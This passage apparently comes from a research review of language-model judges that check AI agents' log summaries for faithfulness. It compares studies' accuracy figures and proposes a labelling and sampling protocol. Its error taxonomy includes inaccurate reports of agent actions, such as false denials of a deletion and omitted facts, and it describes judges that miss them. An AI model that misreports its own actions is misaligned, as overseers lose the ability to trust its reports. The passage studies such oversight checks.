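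The 41% recall is also hard to generalize. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich chose the claims according to the judge's verdicts, so the sample doesn't show how often it accepts claims in ordinary use. They also drew only on claims that their matching rules couldn't settle, which are probably harder than average. Within the sample, the person rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the judge accepted (56%) and 26 of the 33 that it rejected (79%). If those rates held and the judge accepted 80% of all such claims, its recall would be only 26%:

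$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.79}{0.2 \times 0.79 + 0.8 \times 0.56} = 0.26$$

The judge's warnings are more useful to a user than its approvals, because most of the warnings matched the person's judgment but fewer than half of the approvals did.

Some of the disagreement may come from forcing a yes-or-no answer. The human coder had previously coded the same claims with a third option, "partial", and chose it in 77% of the judgments. Kappa for that version was 0.106. If most claims are partly supported, two careful readers can agree about the evidence and still give opposite verdicts. The study had only one human coder, so it can't show how often that happens.

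### Human ratings of narratives about logs

Vineis and colleagues compared a model judge with human ratings of 86 narratives about agents' logs. Some narratives were based on their pipeline's structured reports, some on structured reports that a language model wrote in one step, and some directly on the raw logs. The judge checked each narrative against the pipeline's report, while the human raters assessed its faithfulness to the original log.

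The judge caught 14 of the 16 narratives that the human annotator rated unfaithful, a recall of 88%. The published percentages imply that it also rejected 20 of the 70 narratives rated faithful, for a balanced accuracy of about 79%. Only one of those 20 was written from the pipeline's own report. The judge may have rejected many of the others because they differed from the report it was given, which reproduced only about 82% of the human version.

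The judge did much worse at noticing omissions:

| Question | Human rejections that the judge caught | Narratives it wrongly rejected | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the narrative faithful to the log? | 14 of 16 | 20 of 70 | 0.63 |
| Does it include all the essential information? | 9 of 25 | 2 of 61 | 0.28 |
| Is it faithful to the structured report it came from? | 0 of 3 | 1 of 60 | −0.09 |

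(Weighted kappa counts a large difference between two ratings as worse than a small one.)

The judge gave a positive rating to all 23 narratives written directly from the raw logs, including the seven that the annotator considered incomplete. This fits the earlier evidence that model judges have trouble noticing missing facts, and it means that a high faithfulness score can't replace a check for omissions.

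The last row is a real example of the problem with rare verdicts described earlier. The judge and the annotator agreed on 94% of those narratives, but the judge missed all three that the annotator rejected.

### Why FaithDetector scored higher

FaithDetector's balanced accuracy of 92.4% seems to contradict these results. But the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Vineis and colleagues | FaithDetector |
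|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 99 difficult claims, chosen by the judge's verdict | 86 narratives about 32 question-answering logs | 2,356 claims from 409 randomly sampled coding reports |
| Share that people rejected | 64% | 19% | 21% |
| When people rejected an item | No action in the log supported it | They disagreed that the whole narrative was faithful; "partially agree" counted as acceptance | They found counterevidence or an assertion beyond the records |
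| What the judge read | The claim and candidate log entries | The narrative and a structured report | The full report and the preceding log |
| Judge | Probably Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study used for other steps | Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor | GPT-6 Astra |
| Balanced accuracy | 61% | 79% for faithfulness, 66% for completeness | 92.4% |

The prompt accounts for about 15 points of FaithDetector's score, judging by the earlier comparison with a single open question. None of the studies varied the other factors separately, so they can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from a stronger model, easier claims or better evidence.

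FaithDetector's test also left out claims that the records couldn't settle, and its labels came from the team that built it. In the study of 99 claims, the person had to give a yes-or-no verdict on every claim, including the many that had seemed only partly supported.

The judge in that study may belong to the same model family as most of the agents, which could also explain its lenient judgments. Models don't always favor their own work, though. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other models did, while Llama 3.1 rated its own lower. Repeating the test with judges from several families would show whether the judge's family matters for logs.

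### A test that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of SummaC or QAGS with human labels on action logs. Their scores on news can't fill the gap, and neither can a language model's score on logs. A useful test would run all three kinds of check on the same claims and report the results separately for each type of error:

| Error type | Example from the invoice log | What to use for measuring false alarms |
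|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | "The agent renamed the April file." | Claims that name the right actor |
| Wrong object or version | "The agent deleted march.xlsx." | Claims that name the right file or version |
| Unsupported purpose | "The change was meant to correct a typing error." | Purposes stated in the user's request |
| Overstated result | "The agent emailed the March sheet to Dana." | Results that the log confirms |
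| Wrong count or order | "The agent took nine actions." | Correct counts and sequences |
| False denial | "The agent deleted nothing." | Denials that a complete log supports |
| Omission | No mention of the deleted April file | Key facts that the summary includes |

Researchers should sample sessions at random, not select them based on complaints or the results of a check being tested. The sample should include office work and web browsing as well as programming, since nearly all the current evidence on real logs comes from coding agents. Researchers should keep claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the log and label them as undecidable.

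Measuring how well a check catches rare errors would require a large sample. To measure recall to within about 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 examples of each error type. Yang and colleagues found 484 unfaithful claims in a random sample of 2,356. In their separate collection of user complaints, 8.3% of the faulty claims were wrong attributions. If that share also applied to the random sample, finding 100 wrong attributions would mean reviewing about 5,900 claims from 1,000 reports. Trajel's reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per log. At that rate, the review would take one person around 170 hours, and coding logs may take longer.

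Planting errors, for instance by changing the actor in a supported claim, would take less work. Results on planted errors belong in a separate table, because these errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

At least three people should label each claim independently, seeing the full log and the user's request but not any check's verdict. Splitting sentences into single facts first would make it harder to overlook one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence. Three labels should cover claims that the log supports, contradicts or leaves open, and a fourth should cover claims with more than one fair reading. To identify omissions, the raters should list the key facts before they read the summary, because its choice of topics could influence theirs.

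Researchers should give all the checks the same sentences made from the log. They should run SummaC once with single entries as the premise and once with the whole log, to tell whether a poor result comes from the splitting or the NLI model. They should also run the language model both with a simple question and with detailed instructions. Each check's cut-off should be set on separate sessions and be the same for all error types, since a user won't know in advance which type a summary contains.

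Researchers should report each check's recall and false-alarm rate for each error type as the main results, scoring omissions separately from claims. They should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole sessions, because several claims in one report may share the same mistake. They should also score each human rater against the consensus of the others. If one careful person catches only 70% of unsupported purposes by that measure, a check that catches 65% does nearly as well. Catching 65% of wrong actors would be poor if people catch almost all of them.
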